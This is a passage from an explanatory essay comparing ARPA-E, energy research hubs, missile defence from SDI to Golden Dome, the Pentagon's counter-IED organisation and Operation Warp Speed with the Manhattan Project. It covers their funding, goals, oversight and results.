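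ARPA-E is modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The president appoints its director, but program directors on short fixed terms choose projects largely on their own judgment. Each designs a program around a technical problem and can stop funding a project that misses its milestones. Program directors have unusual freedom for people inside a government department, but far less authority and money than Groves had. The average project has received about $2.5 million.

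The Defense Department, which runs DARPA, buys weapons, so a successful DARPA project has an obvious customer. ARPA-E is part of the Energy Department, which doesn't buy power stations, so its project teams have to find private investors. Many have done so, which is the agency's best evidence of success.

An August 2026 National Academies review found that ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. At least 173 companies grew out of those projects and raised another $15.2 billion in private equity (Hiar 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). Companies that won awards later obtained more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected applicants (Lowry 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). That comparison is better than most evidence about research agencies, but it somewhat overstates ARPA-E's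 effect because program directors try to pick the strongest applicants, some of whom would have done well anyway.

The successes include Fervo, which drills deep wells for geothermal power and became a publicly traded company in 2026, and Form Energy, whose iron-air batteries can store electricity for days. Natron Energy used ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries and in 2024 announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, but investors would not fund the factory and the company closed in 2025. Grist attributes this to weaker demand for electric vehicles caused by Donald Trump's re-election. Cheap Chinese lithium batteries probably hurt Natron as well.

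The Energy Innovation Hubs came closer to the Manhattan Project model. Steven Chu, a physicist who became energy secretary in 2009, wanted eight large teams, each working on one problem in one place, or at least under one director. His department said it had modelled their management on the Manhattan Project and on Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Congress funded three hubs at first and two more later. The five worked on nuclear reactor simulation, efficient buildings, fuel from sunlight, batteries, and scarce materials such as rare earths. Each received about $25 million a year for five years. The Manhattan Project had spent nearly $25 million every two weeks on average, in 1940s dollars.

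Mission Innovation was a pledge by 20 countries, made at the Paris climate conference in November 2015, to double their public spending on clean energy research in five years. For the United States, that meant going from $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion. The initiative had a small secretariat but no budget of its own and no power over any member's spending. By 2020 the members' combined spending had risen by somewhat more than a third. In the United States, the Trump administration repeatedly asked Congress for deep cuts to energy research. Congress refused and usually added money, but far too little to double US spending.

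Alexander probably did more for energy research through his work as a legislator than through the grand challenges he proposed. While he chaired his subcommittee, ARPA-E's appropriation rose from $280 million in fiscal 2015 to $427 million in fiscal 2021, although the White House proposed abolishing the agency every year from fiscal 2018 to 2021.

### Five times the energy at a fifth of the cost

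When the battery hub opened at the end of 2012, it promised batteries with five times the energy density of the best then on sale, at one fifth of the cost, within five years. The Energy Department gave it up to $120 million. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago led the hub, the physicist George Crabtree directed it, and other national laboratories, universities and companies took part.

A lithium-ion battery works by moving lithium ions back and forth between two solid materials that hold them in their structure. Each ion carries one unit of charge, and the solids that hold them are heavy, which limits how much energy a kilogram can store. Companies were already improving these batteries, so the hub looked for something different:

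- Magnesium ions carry two units of charge each, so the same number can move twice as much. The extra charge also makes them stick, and they crawl through most solids.
- Lithium and sulphur react chemically to form new compounds, which stores more energy for the weight. The compounds tend to dissolve, and the battery wears out.
- Flow batteries keep their active ingredients in tanks of liquid. They are too bulky for most cars but could be cheap enough for a power grid.

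The researchers used computers to screen more than 24,000 candidate materials and estimated the weight and cost of a complete battery before anyone built it. This led them to drop at least one idea, the lithium-air battery. It seemed very promising in theory because it takes oxygen from the atmosphere, but most of the advantage disappeared once the team accounted for the equipment needed to purify and pump the air.

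After five years the hub had laboratory prototypes, a good deal of new chemistry and several start-ups. One of its researchers, Yet-Ming Chiang, had co-founded Form Energy. But the hub had not met its target of a battery that stored five times the energy at a fifth of the cost. In 2018 the department renewed the hub for another five years and $120 million, and it turned to designing materials atom by atom, without a comparable headline target.

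Meanwhile, ordinary lithium-ion batteries nearly met the cost half of the goal on time. Annual surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF put the average pack price at about $800 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2011, $209 in 2017, $156 in 2019 (just under a fifth of the 2011 price) and $108 in 2025. The 2025 price was still slightly above the hub's own, stricter target of $100. Energy density has risen much more slowly, and no mass-market battery stores five times as much energy per kilogram as the good ones of 2011.

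The hub's failure is therefore a weak argument against research. It deliberately chose the harder problem, with about $24 million a year, and left lithium-ion to industry. The mistake was setting a five-year deadline. Nobody yet knew how to make magnesium move quickly through a solid, so the deadline was a guess about when somebody would find out. The National Cancer Institute's virus programme had the same difficulty.

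### What made solar panels and batteries cheap

Solar panels fell in price even faster than batteries. Forbes's $250 million prize was for a large solar plant that generated electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. American developers were building plants that met this target by the mid-2010s without a prize.

In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT tried to work out why solar panels had become so much cheaper. They wrote the cost of a panel as an equation, with terms for the amount and price of silicon, the share of sunlight that the cells convert, the size of the factory and the proportion of cells that are faulty. This let them calculate how much each change contributed to the roughly 97% fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Better conversion of sunlight, for instance, accounted for almost a quarter of the fall. They then traced each change back to research, to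 larger factories or to practice on the production line.

The MIT team found that research was the largest cause of the fall over the whole period, with larger factories close behind after 2001. This gives Hoffert and Alexander only limited support, because much of the research was done by companies that expected to sell panels, and for most of this time few people would have bought panels without a subsidy. When the team counted company research and larger factories as effects of the market, it credited about 60% of the fall to policies that had enlarged the market. The share depends on how much of that research and building companies would have done without those policies, which nobody can observe.

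Governments outside the United States created most of that market. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and German electricity customers paid for this through their bills. Chinese companies built factories to supply the Germans, then expanded with help from their government. China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's panels. The MIT figures end in 2012, so they exclude most of China's expansion, and the share due to mass production would probably be larger today.

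This supports Yang and Oppenheimer's view that buyers are needed, but not quite their choice of policy. They favoured rules that treat all technologies alike, whereas Germany paid more than five times as much for solar power as for wind. Under a plain limit on emissions, utilities would have made the cheapest cuts first, and solar panels in 2000 were far from the cheapest option. The German government's choice to favour solar cost the country's electricity customers a great deal, and much of the benefit went to the rest of the world.

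Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik estimated in 2021 that public and private research, most of it in chemistry and materials, produced more than half of the fall in lithium-ion battery costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They attributed the second-largest share to larger factories.

These batteries first sold in products where their price mattered little. Sony began selling them for camcorders in 1991, and laptops and mobile phones followed. A laptop battery holds about 0.05 kilowatt-hours, so even at $1,000 per kilowatt-hour it added only $50 to the price of an expensive machine. At that rate, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost $60,000. At 2025 battery prices, it costs about $6,500. By the time carmakers became large customers, two decades of electronics sales had paid for much of the improvement in batteries. Subsidies for electric cars in China, Europe and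 the United States helped pay for the rest.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

ARPA-E has survived the second Trump administration so far, with less money.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $460 million |
| 2026 | $200 million | $350 million |
| 2027 | $200 million | Undecided; a House committee approved $300 million |

The first request, in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), would have cut the agency by 57%. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research funding, asked for $500 million instead. Congress is funding the government for fiscal 2027 through a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The National Academies' review recommended giving the agency reliable funding overall and tripling the roughly $40 million a year it spends helping earlier winners reach the market. Chris Bataille,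 an energy researcher at Columbia University who was not involved in the review, told Grist that the hardest clean energy problems receive perhaps a hundredth of the money they need.

The agency's priorities have changed with the administration's. In April 2026 it committed $135 million to fusion over 18 months, about as much as it had spent on fusion since 2014 (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization*, 2026). On 2 December it launched FASTER, a trial of quicker funding decisions for exploratory research (Patel, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, 2026). The battery hub closed in 2023, and in 2024 the department chose two successors, led by Argonne and Stanford, to share up to $125 million over five years.

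Other clean energy research faces deeper cuts. Wind, solar and hydrogen research received $480 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration requested nothing for it, and the House committee agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Solar panels are now cheap, so there is a case for leaving them to industry. The National Academies' reviewers also thought ARPA-E should move on to harder problems, such as making steel and cement without carbon emissions and storing electricity from summer to winter.

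But Congress has also been withdrawing support from buyers. A July 2025 law ended the federal tax credit for new electric cars that September. Under the same law, wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to claim their tax credits. A company that demonstrates a new battery with ARPA-E's help now has fewer American customers for it.

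## Giving a military office special powers: missile defence and roadside bombs

Efforts to stop nuclear missiles and roadside bombs have come closer to the form of the original Manhattan Project than any of the civilian programmes. They had a government buyer from the start, whereas clean energy had to look for customers. They also had a good deal of secrecy and a head who answered to one of the two most senior officials in the Pentagon. But their opponents could watch what the Americans built and look for a way around it. Groves did not have this problem, because uranium was hard to separate for physical reasons that stayed the same whatever he built.

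### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on the scientists "who gave us nuclear weapons" to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had invited 52 scientists and security experts to watch the speech at the White House, according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*. The guests included Edward Teller, a Los Alamos veteran who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb.

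The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run it. Its director, James Abrahamson, was an Air Force general who had managed the space shuttle programme. He reported directly to Weinberger and took over missile defence projects that the armed services had been running separately.

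He still had to ask Congress for money every year. The administration planned to spend about $26 billion in the first five years, and Congress appropriated a little over half of that. By 1993 the total had reached about $30 billion, roughly twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, and SDIO had not deployed a national missile defence.

The basic science was far from settled. A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then releases warheads that coast through space for about 20 minutes before they fall on their targets. The best time to hit the missile is while its engines are burning, when it is bright, fragile and still carrying all its warheads. Hitting it then requires weapons in orbit or beams that cross thousands of kilometres. SDIO paid for several approaches, including lasers, particle beams and small interceptor rockets. In 1987 a panel of the American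 Physical Society judged that researchers needed another decade or more just to find out whether the beam weapons could work.

### Why the finish line moves

Even a working weapon would have had to overcome Soviet countermeasures, which could have changed the threat before the defence was ready. There is no air in space to slow a foil balloon, so it travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release dozens of balloons with warheads hidden in a few of them. It can also build more missiles, or rockets that finish burning before an interceptor arrives.

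In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed a test for missile defences. A defence had to survive an attack on itself, and each addition to it had to cost less than the other side would spend to overcome that addition. For example, if an interceptor costs $10 million and a decoy that wastes it costs $1 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union and could have sustained a poor ratio for a while, but a larger budget would only have delayed the point at which the Soviet Union could overcome the defence.

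Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union", since a country with a shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Reagan had admitted in his speech that other countries might see defences combined with American missiles as aggressive. The perceived threat gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to look for countermeasures.

Over the following years the goal shrank:

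| Year | What the defence was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Nuclear missiles in general |
| 1987 | About 30% of the warheads in the first wave of a Soviet attack |
| 1991 | A limited or accidental attack of up to 200 warheads |
| 1993 | Mainly shorter-range missiles aimed at troops and allies abroad |
| 2004 | A few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea |

The collapse of the Soviet Union explains some of this, but the Pentagon had already given up on a near-perfect shield in 1987, when the Soviet arsenal was close to its largest. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed SDIO and placed it under the official in charge of ordinary weapons buying, so it no longer reported directly to the secretary.

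SDIO helped to develop interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The Pentagon first deployed such interceptors to defend against long-range missiles in 2004, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Some of Reagan's officials also credit the programme with helping to end the Cold War, because Mikhail Gorbachev tried hard to restrict it at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. The next year, however, Gorbachev signed a major arms treaty that placed no limits on it.

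### Tests that outsiders could not check

Secrecy made it harder to judge how well the research was going. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Teller promoted the X-ray laser, which a nuclear explosion would power. In 1983 he wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons design work, thought this was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. The letter and the test data were secret, so few outside physicists could judge who was right. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985, and the government dropped the laser in 1992.

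In June 1984, after three misses, an Army interceptor struck a dummy warhead above the Pacific. Nine years later, former officials alleged that the Army had rigged the test. Congress's auditors at GAO found that the Army had planned to deceive Soviet observers by blowing up the target if an interceptor passed near it, but they found no evidence that the plan had affected the successful test. However, the Army had heated the target and flown it side-on, which made it easier for the interceptor to detect. GAO had already reported in 1992 that SDIO had misdescribed the results of four of seven later flight tests.

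The Pentagon's own advisers were sceptical too. In 1987 a Defense Science Board panel concluded that nobody could confidently assess the performance, cost or schedule of the proposed first phase. SDIO's estimate of that cost fell from $115 billion to $69 billion within a few months in 1988. Abrahamson's position near the top of the department gave him authority over the services, but it also let him take his claims to Weinberger, an enthusiast, without much independent testing. Most of the correction came from outside the chain of command, from physicists, auditors and the committees that cut his budget.

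### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield with an executive order in January 2025. That March General Michael Guetlein, then second in command of the Space Force, told a defence industry audience that the job was "on the order of magnitude of Manhattan Project", as Fox News reported. In May Trump chose a design for the shield, which he now called Golden Dome. He said it would cost $175 billion and promised to have it working by the end of his term in January 2029.

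Groves knew what he was supposed to make before he began. Fortune (2025) reported that when Trump chose his design for Golden Dome, the military was still writing the project's requirements. The project also had no money yet. Two months later, Congress provided nearly $25 billion, and the Senate confirmed Guetlein as the programme's head, reporting directly to Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg (Department of Defense's *General Guetlein to Lead the Office of Golden Dome for America*).

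Guetlein described his authority at an April 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). He has operational control of the Missile Defense Agency, SDIO's successor, and its director also serves as his deputy. He called these powers "unprecedented" and told senators that his greatest challenge was organisational rather than technical.

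Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*New Acquisition Czars Say They're Not Trying to Blow Up the System*) that the arrangement creates "a double chain of command" and questioned how it fits with laws that require programmes to report through their own service. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, sees bypassing the normal chain as the main advantage, because a dispute in a low-level office can otherwise take a very long time to reach somebody with the power to settle it. Groves's appointment in 1942 solved much the same problem. Guetlein says his office is temporary and will hand its work back to the services, but Matt Donovan, another former official, doubts that an office led by a four-star general will close so easily. The Pentagon has since given similar direct reporting lines to the managers of bombers,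 submarines and drones.

The goal may already be shrinking, as Reagan's did. Trump's order called for a defence against any foreign aerial attack. At the April hearing Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's head of space policy, listed accidental, unauthorised, rogue, "decapitation" (meant to kill the national leadership) and coercive attacks. That list leaves out an all-out Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein still promised the same senators a defence "that protects every American".

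### Pricing a secret system

Estimates of the cost differ enormously, partly because they describe different systems.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | A working system by January 2029 |
| Guetlein, 2026 | $185 billion | Building the system over about ten years |
| American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion | A range of possible systems |
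| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Building a system to match Trump's order and running it for 20 years |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, had to assume a design because the Pentagon has not released its plan. Most of the estimated cost is for interceptor satellites. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to help. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to stop about ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. At $22 million each, one full set costs about $170 billion. Each satellite lasts five years, so 20 years of coverage takes four sets, or nearly $690 billion. Other expenses bring the total for this layer to $743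 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile in the attack.

An attacker who adds ten missiles at the same site could force the defender to buy roughly as many satellites again. On these figures, the design fails Nitze's test by a wide margin. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion system (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Guetlein says CBO priced the wrong system because it assumed older technology meant for defending small areas. He plans to connect sensors and weapons across the whole country and use AI, advanced computing and directed energy. At the April hearing, Senator Angus King of Maine challenged him, saying that defending the island of Guam will cost about $3.5 billion, so $175 billion would pay for only 50 such defences. Guetlein replied by comparing the system to a museum, which can be guarded without a separate set of guards for every jewel.

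He may well be right that his system differs from CBO's, but outsiders can't tell whether it would be cheaper. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, says his office has asked for briefings but has not been able to meet the programme's officials. He also doubts that high-energy lasers in space will be ready in the near term. In July 2026 GAO recommended that programmes meant to quickly deliver systems combining several technologies should start only with mature technologies, or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed.

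### Congress and the money for Golden Dome

The first $25 billion for Golden Dome came through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The money bypassed the annual appropriations bills, and the Pentagon can spend it over several years and for almost any purpose. In January 2026 House and Senate appropriators complained that they had been "unable to effectively assess" Golden Dome's resources or oversee its plans, because the Pentagon had not given them enough budget information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* reported that the appropriators demanded a detailed spending plan and quarterly updates.

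The Pentagon nevertheless used the same route for fiscal 2027, asking for $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in the ordinary budget. When Berkowitz told King that this was a one-time request, King pointed out that it was the second year running. King objected to the procedure more than to the amount, because reconciliation made defence spending partisan and bypassed the committees that normally examine it.

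By August the danger was that Congress would provide too little money. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Guetlein was appealing for help, a year after the Pentagon had forbidden officials to talk about the programme. Vannevar Bush had a president's discretionary money when he kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress, whereas Golden Dome's leaders needed the votes of legislators they had kept short of information.

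DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) describes Senate appropriators' own plan, released in November. It would provide about $9.8 billion through the ordinary budget, a little over half of the Pentagon's total request, and move that money from special Golden Dome accounts into existing ones. The appropriators supported the programme but wrote that relying so heavily on one-time money "threatens the success" of it. They also noted the gap between CBO's estimate and the programme's own, and asked for an independent estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

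Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that month that she was not worried about the budget delay because the office had already committed all its first funding to contracts. This is evidence that special money can speed up a programme. Holmes also said the command system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the Pentagon has released few details of those tests.

The programme now aims for a first operational capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035, six years after Trump's original date. In 2025 officials planned to hold the first major test in the last quarter of 2028, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*. If both 2028 dates hold, the Pentagon will declare part of the system ready before that test. Groves needed open-ended money for about three years, but a shield whose satellites must be replaced every five years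 would need it for as long as the country wanted a shield, and nothing commits future Congresses to provide it.

### Roadside bombs

Unlike missile defence, the campaign against roadside bombs, which the Pentagon calls improvised explosive devices (IEDs), had to keep up with a war already under way. *There was a two-year learning curve* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that IEDs had killed more than 100 American soldiers in Iraq in the first half of 2004, and that attacks were approaching 15 a day. General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, asked the Pentagon for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to defeat them.

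The Army already had a small task force on roadside bombs. The Pentagon turned it into a joint task force, and the deputy secretary told the services to send their "best, brightest, and most capable personnel" (the Department of Defense's *Joint Improvised Explosive Device (IED) Defeat*). In January 2006 it became the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary. By 2008 it had more than 3,000 staff and about $4 billion a year, according to Military Times (2016).

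JIEDDO also had unusually flexible funding. Congress normally divides defence funds into separate accounts for research, purchases and operations, and a service has to plan its budget about two years ahead. JIEDDO's fund could pay for equipment, training, facilities or staff, and the defence secretary could move money from it into other accounts after notifying Congress. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) put total appropriations at more than $18 billion by the end of fiscal 2011, about three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's cost, adjusted for inflation. That excludes over $40 billion for armoured trucks, which a separate task force bought.

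The bombers had far less money but could change their methods within weeks:

1. Many early bombs in Iraq used radio triggers, such as the remote controls for garage doors. American forces brought in jammers to block the signals.
2. Some insurgents switched to cordless phones, whose signals were harder to jam, while others ran a wire to the bomb. By April 2005, Veterans for Common Sense (2005) reported, patrols were learning to search houses that had several telephone wires but no telephone.
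3. As the Americans added armour, insurgents made more use of charges that fire a slug of metal through it. Many of these had infrared triggers, which a radio jammer does not affect.
4. In Afghanistan, bombers buried plastic containers of fertiliser-based explosive with pressure switches that held very little metal, so metal detectors often missed them.

Jammers still mattered after the second step, because a bomber using a wire has to stay nearby and soldiers can follow the wire. Each countermeasure took away one of the bombers' easier options. But JIEDDO could never finish the job as Groves had, because success against one kind of bomb encouraged people to build another. Some officers had expected this. After an Army briefing called for a Manhattan Project approach, one of them warned the newsletter Inside the Pentagon that it was a mistake "to throw [technology] and money at problems".

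### 1,340 projects and no list

The Pentagon did not know how many counter-IED projects it was paying for. GAO's *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012) used a survey to count them and identified 1,340 possible projects at 45 organisations since fiscal 2008, including 107 projects at 19 organisations to defeat bombs set off by mobile phones. JIEDDO did not return surveys for 81% of its projects. Its officials said that the staff who knew about the inactive projects had left and that its computer system could not easily retrieve the information.

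Overlap is not always waste, as Groves's enrichment plants had shown, but Groves knew all his routes and could compare them. The Pentagon argued that 60 chemical sensor projects were meant to detect different chemicals. GAO answered that nobody could show this without a full list of projects, and JIEDDO had started and abandoned at least three databases. In one case of overlap, the Defense Intelligence Agency found that a sensor it had sent to the war zone for another purpose could detect IEDs, and asked JIEDDO to fund more work on it. JIEDDO declined, then began developing a system with similar technology the next year. Six other systems, which used beams of energy to neutralise bombs, had cost about $104 million in total, and the services had not worked together on them.

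House investigators concluded in 2008 that it was "impossible to demonstrate" which of JIEDDO's projects were effective or by how much (*House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008)). JIEDDO's 2007 plan had no measures of results. Its next plan had some, but JIEDDO stopped using them after deciding that they were not relevant to its goals. The underlying problem was that the Pentagon never turned JIEDDO's mission, to defeat IEDs as "weapons of strategic influence", into a target that anyone could check.

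Inside Defense reported in 2010 that GAO accepted that JIEDDO's overall effect was difficult to measure, but faulted the organization for having no consistent way of gathering the data. Although a commander can't easily withhold jammers from half his convoys as a test, he can record which patrols carried which equipment and what happened to them.

### What happened to casualties

Air Force and Army leaders who defend such programmes usually point to speed, and JIEDDO had a strong case. Its director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, said that incidents in Iraq had fallen from about 2,800 a month in late 2006 to around 500, with fewer than ten deaths in each of the most recent months (Air & Space Forces Magazine). JIEDDO's leaders also argued that insurgents had to plant several times as many bombs in 2007 as in 2004 to cause one casualty. JIEDDO could pay at once for equipment that troops might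 have waited years for under normal procedures, and a jammer that worked against half the bombs in 2006 was more useful to them than a better one in 2010.

The fall in casualties per bomb is the more convincing figure because it depends less on how many bombs insurgents planted, but it combines the effects of jammers, armour, training and experience. Much of the fall in total incidents came from other changes in Iraq. In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 more troops, many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda, and a large Shia militia declared a ceasefire.

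JIEDDO was also responsible for countering bombs in Afghanistan, where GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) found incidents rising significantly while those in Iraq declined. In 2011 insurgents used about 16,500 bombs against US forces in Afghanistan, counting those that soldiers found before they exploded. JIEDDO's equipment alone could not bring the number of bombs down. This does not mean the equipment failed, because more American troops had arrived by then, which gave bombers more targets.

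The armoured trucks, called Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), are a useful comparison. They have a V-shaped underside that deflects blasts, and manufacturers already understood the design. Marines in Iraq asked for more than 1,000 of them in 2005, but the request stalled. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the trucks his top priority and gave them a DX rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a defence order before others. Factories then delivered thousands within about a year. Gates was sure that the trucks saved lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found them no better at preventing deaths than lighter armoured vehicles that cost about a third as much, though the military disputed their data. Special authority worked very well for getting a known product built, but the question of whether it was the best product to buy was left until afterwards.

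JIEDDO shrank as the wars wound down and became an agency with a new name. In 2016 the Pentagon absorbed it into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose main work is countering weapons of mass destruction. Because of the reorganisation, GAO closed its recommendation for measurable goals as "not implemented", according to its own record. In August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that some of the equipment had still not been proved effective. The agency's officials replied that they had assessed some of it, though in some cases with "insufficient data".

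## Buying a product before it exists: Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to produce a Covid-19 vaccine. President Trump announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorised two vaccines that December. Bombers had defeated JIEDDO's jammers by changing their triggers, but the coronavirus did not mutate fast enough to defeat the first vaccines before factories had made hundreds of millions of doses.

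### From MP2 to Warp Speed

Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, urged a Manhattan Project for vaccines in a February 2020 memo. In March, a dozen prominent scientists with wealthy backers formed a group billed as a new Manhattan Project, according to Brandeis University's *Rosbash Tapped for Manhattan Project-Style COVID-19 Advisory Group*. Times Higher Education's *Would a ‘viral Manhattan Project’ help overcome Covid-19?* (2020) reported that others wanted a global body to direct research, though some scientists feared that central control would close off promising ideas.

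The plan that went ahead came from two federal officials, Robert Kadlec of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Peter Marks of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines. Nocera and McLean (2023) report that Kadlec, an amateur military historian, called the plan MP2, for Manhattan Project Two. Marks, a Star Trek fan, preferred Warp Speed. On 10 April they briefed the health secretary, Alex Azar, and the three agreed that the Manhattan Project was the wrong image.

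People still compared the plan to the Manhattan Project. On 29 April, while senior White House officials were attacking the plan in a meeting, *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) appeared in Bloomberg and called the plan a "Manhattan Project-style effort". The publicity made the plan very hard to cancel. Trump used the same comparison at the launch on 15 May, according to the White House transcript.

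HHS was already paying for vaccine research, but without much urgency. Its biodefence agency had promised Johnson & Johnson $456 million, and Azar first heard of the deal when his staff asked him to congratulate the company's chief executive. The first human trial was not due until September, and the deal included no reward for going faster.

Azar looked for two people to fill the roles that Oppenheimer and Groves had held in the Manhattan Project. The scientific post went to Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine business at the drug company GSK. He was the only one of six candidates who thought a vaccine was possible by the end of the year. General Gustave Perna, who ran the Army's supply command, took charge of operations. They answered to the health and defence secretaries, and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, protected them from White House infighting. When officials argued over which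 vaccines to support, Slaoui ended the discussion by announcing his choices.

Warp Speed had no appropriation of its own. Its leaders took $10 billion from the pandemic relief law of March 2020 and more from a fund for hospitals. The Treasury secretary had secured some extra money in the relief law with few conditions. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 70% of what the atomic bomb cost.

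### Six candidates and a guaranteed customer

Officials began with about 100 possible vaccines. The *7.30 OWS Briefing Transcript* gives their three tests: early clinical evidence, a good chance of finishing trials by early 2021, and the ability to have tens of millions of doses ready by then. They had no interest in an excellent vaccine that would arrive in January 2022. They settled on six, two from each of three technologies:

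- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, carry genetic instructions in a coating of fat. The patient's own cells follow the instructions to make one of the virus's proteins, and the immune system learns to recognise it.
- Viral vector vaccines, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, use a harmless virus to deliver the instructions.
- Protein vaccines, from Novavax and from Sanofi with GSK, contain protein made in a factory and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

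If each of the six candidates had a 40% chance of working and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was about 95%. Their outcomes were not entirely independent, because all six targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface. If that had been the wrong target, all six would have failed.

Companies had good reason to be wary of developing a pandemic vaccine. Slaoui's division at GSK had rushed to develop an Ebola vaccine in 2014, but the outbreak subsided and the governments that had begged for it lost interest. *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) explains another risk, which is that once a company has spent heavily on a successful vaccine, a government can push the price down to the cost of making it. Companies foresee this and invest too little. An advance purchase, a contract to buy a product before anyone has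 shown that it works, addresses both problems by fixing the quantity and price beforehand.

It can also save time. Companies normally wait for the results of a phase 3 trial, which tests a vaccine on thousands of people, before they build a factory. If a factory costs $300 million and the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, building early wastes $180 million on average. Few companies would accept that loss, but a government losing thousands of citizens and many billions of dollars every week could consider it cheap.

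Under Moderna's August 2020 contract, the government took on the risk of failure by paying the company as it met production milestones, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The price was $12.25 a dose for the first 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The bonus was worth $300 million in total, and Moderna met the deadline with six weeks to spare. Pfizer preferred to carry the risk itself, so the government paid it $19.50 a dose only on delivery, after authorisation.

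The totals below cover the 2020 contracts on Bown's list, including second orders of 100 million doses each placed with Pfizer and Moderna that December.

| Company | Committed in 2020 | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $4.1 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $4.0 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | Never authorised |
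| Johnson & Johnson | $2.0 billion | Authorised February 2021; little used after reports of rare blood clots |
| Novavax | $1.7 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.6 billion | Never authorised, though widely used abroad |

Nearly half of the money went to the four vaccines that contributed little or nothing to the American campaign, because the government could not know in advance which ones would succeed. Bown cites economists whose model suggested that the government should have spent more than three times as much, on 27 candidates. That sum seems reasonable given what the pandemic cost, but the country probably could not have found factories for 27 vaccines.

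### Factories and priority orders

In March 2020 the United States had no spare capacity to make vaccines, according to Carlo de Notaristefani, the drug industry executive who ran manufacturing for Warp Speed. He set out to arrange supplies for 300 million doses of each of six vaccine candidates, or 1.8 billion doses, and his team set up or expanded 23 factories. Army majors led small teams inside most of the plants and reported shortages every day. When commercial flights were full, military cargo planes fetched equipment from abroad. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the Pentagon was also asked for 16 people to fill in as quality inspectors and that the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

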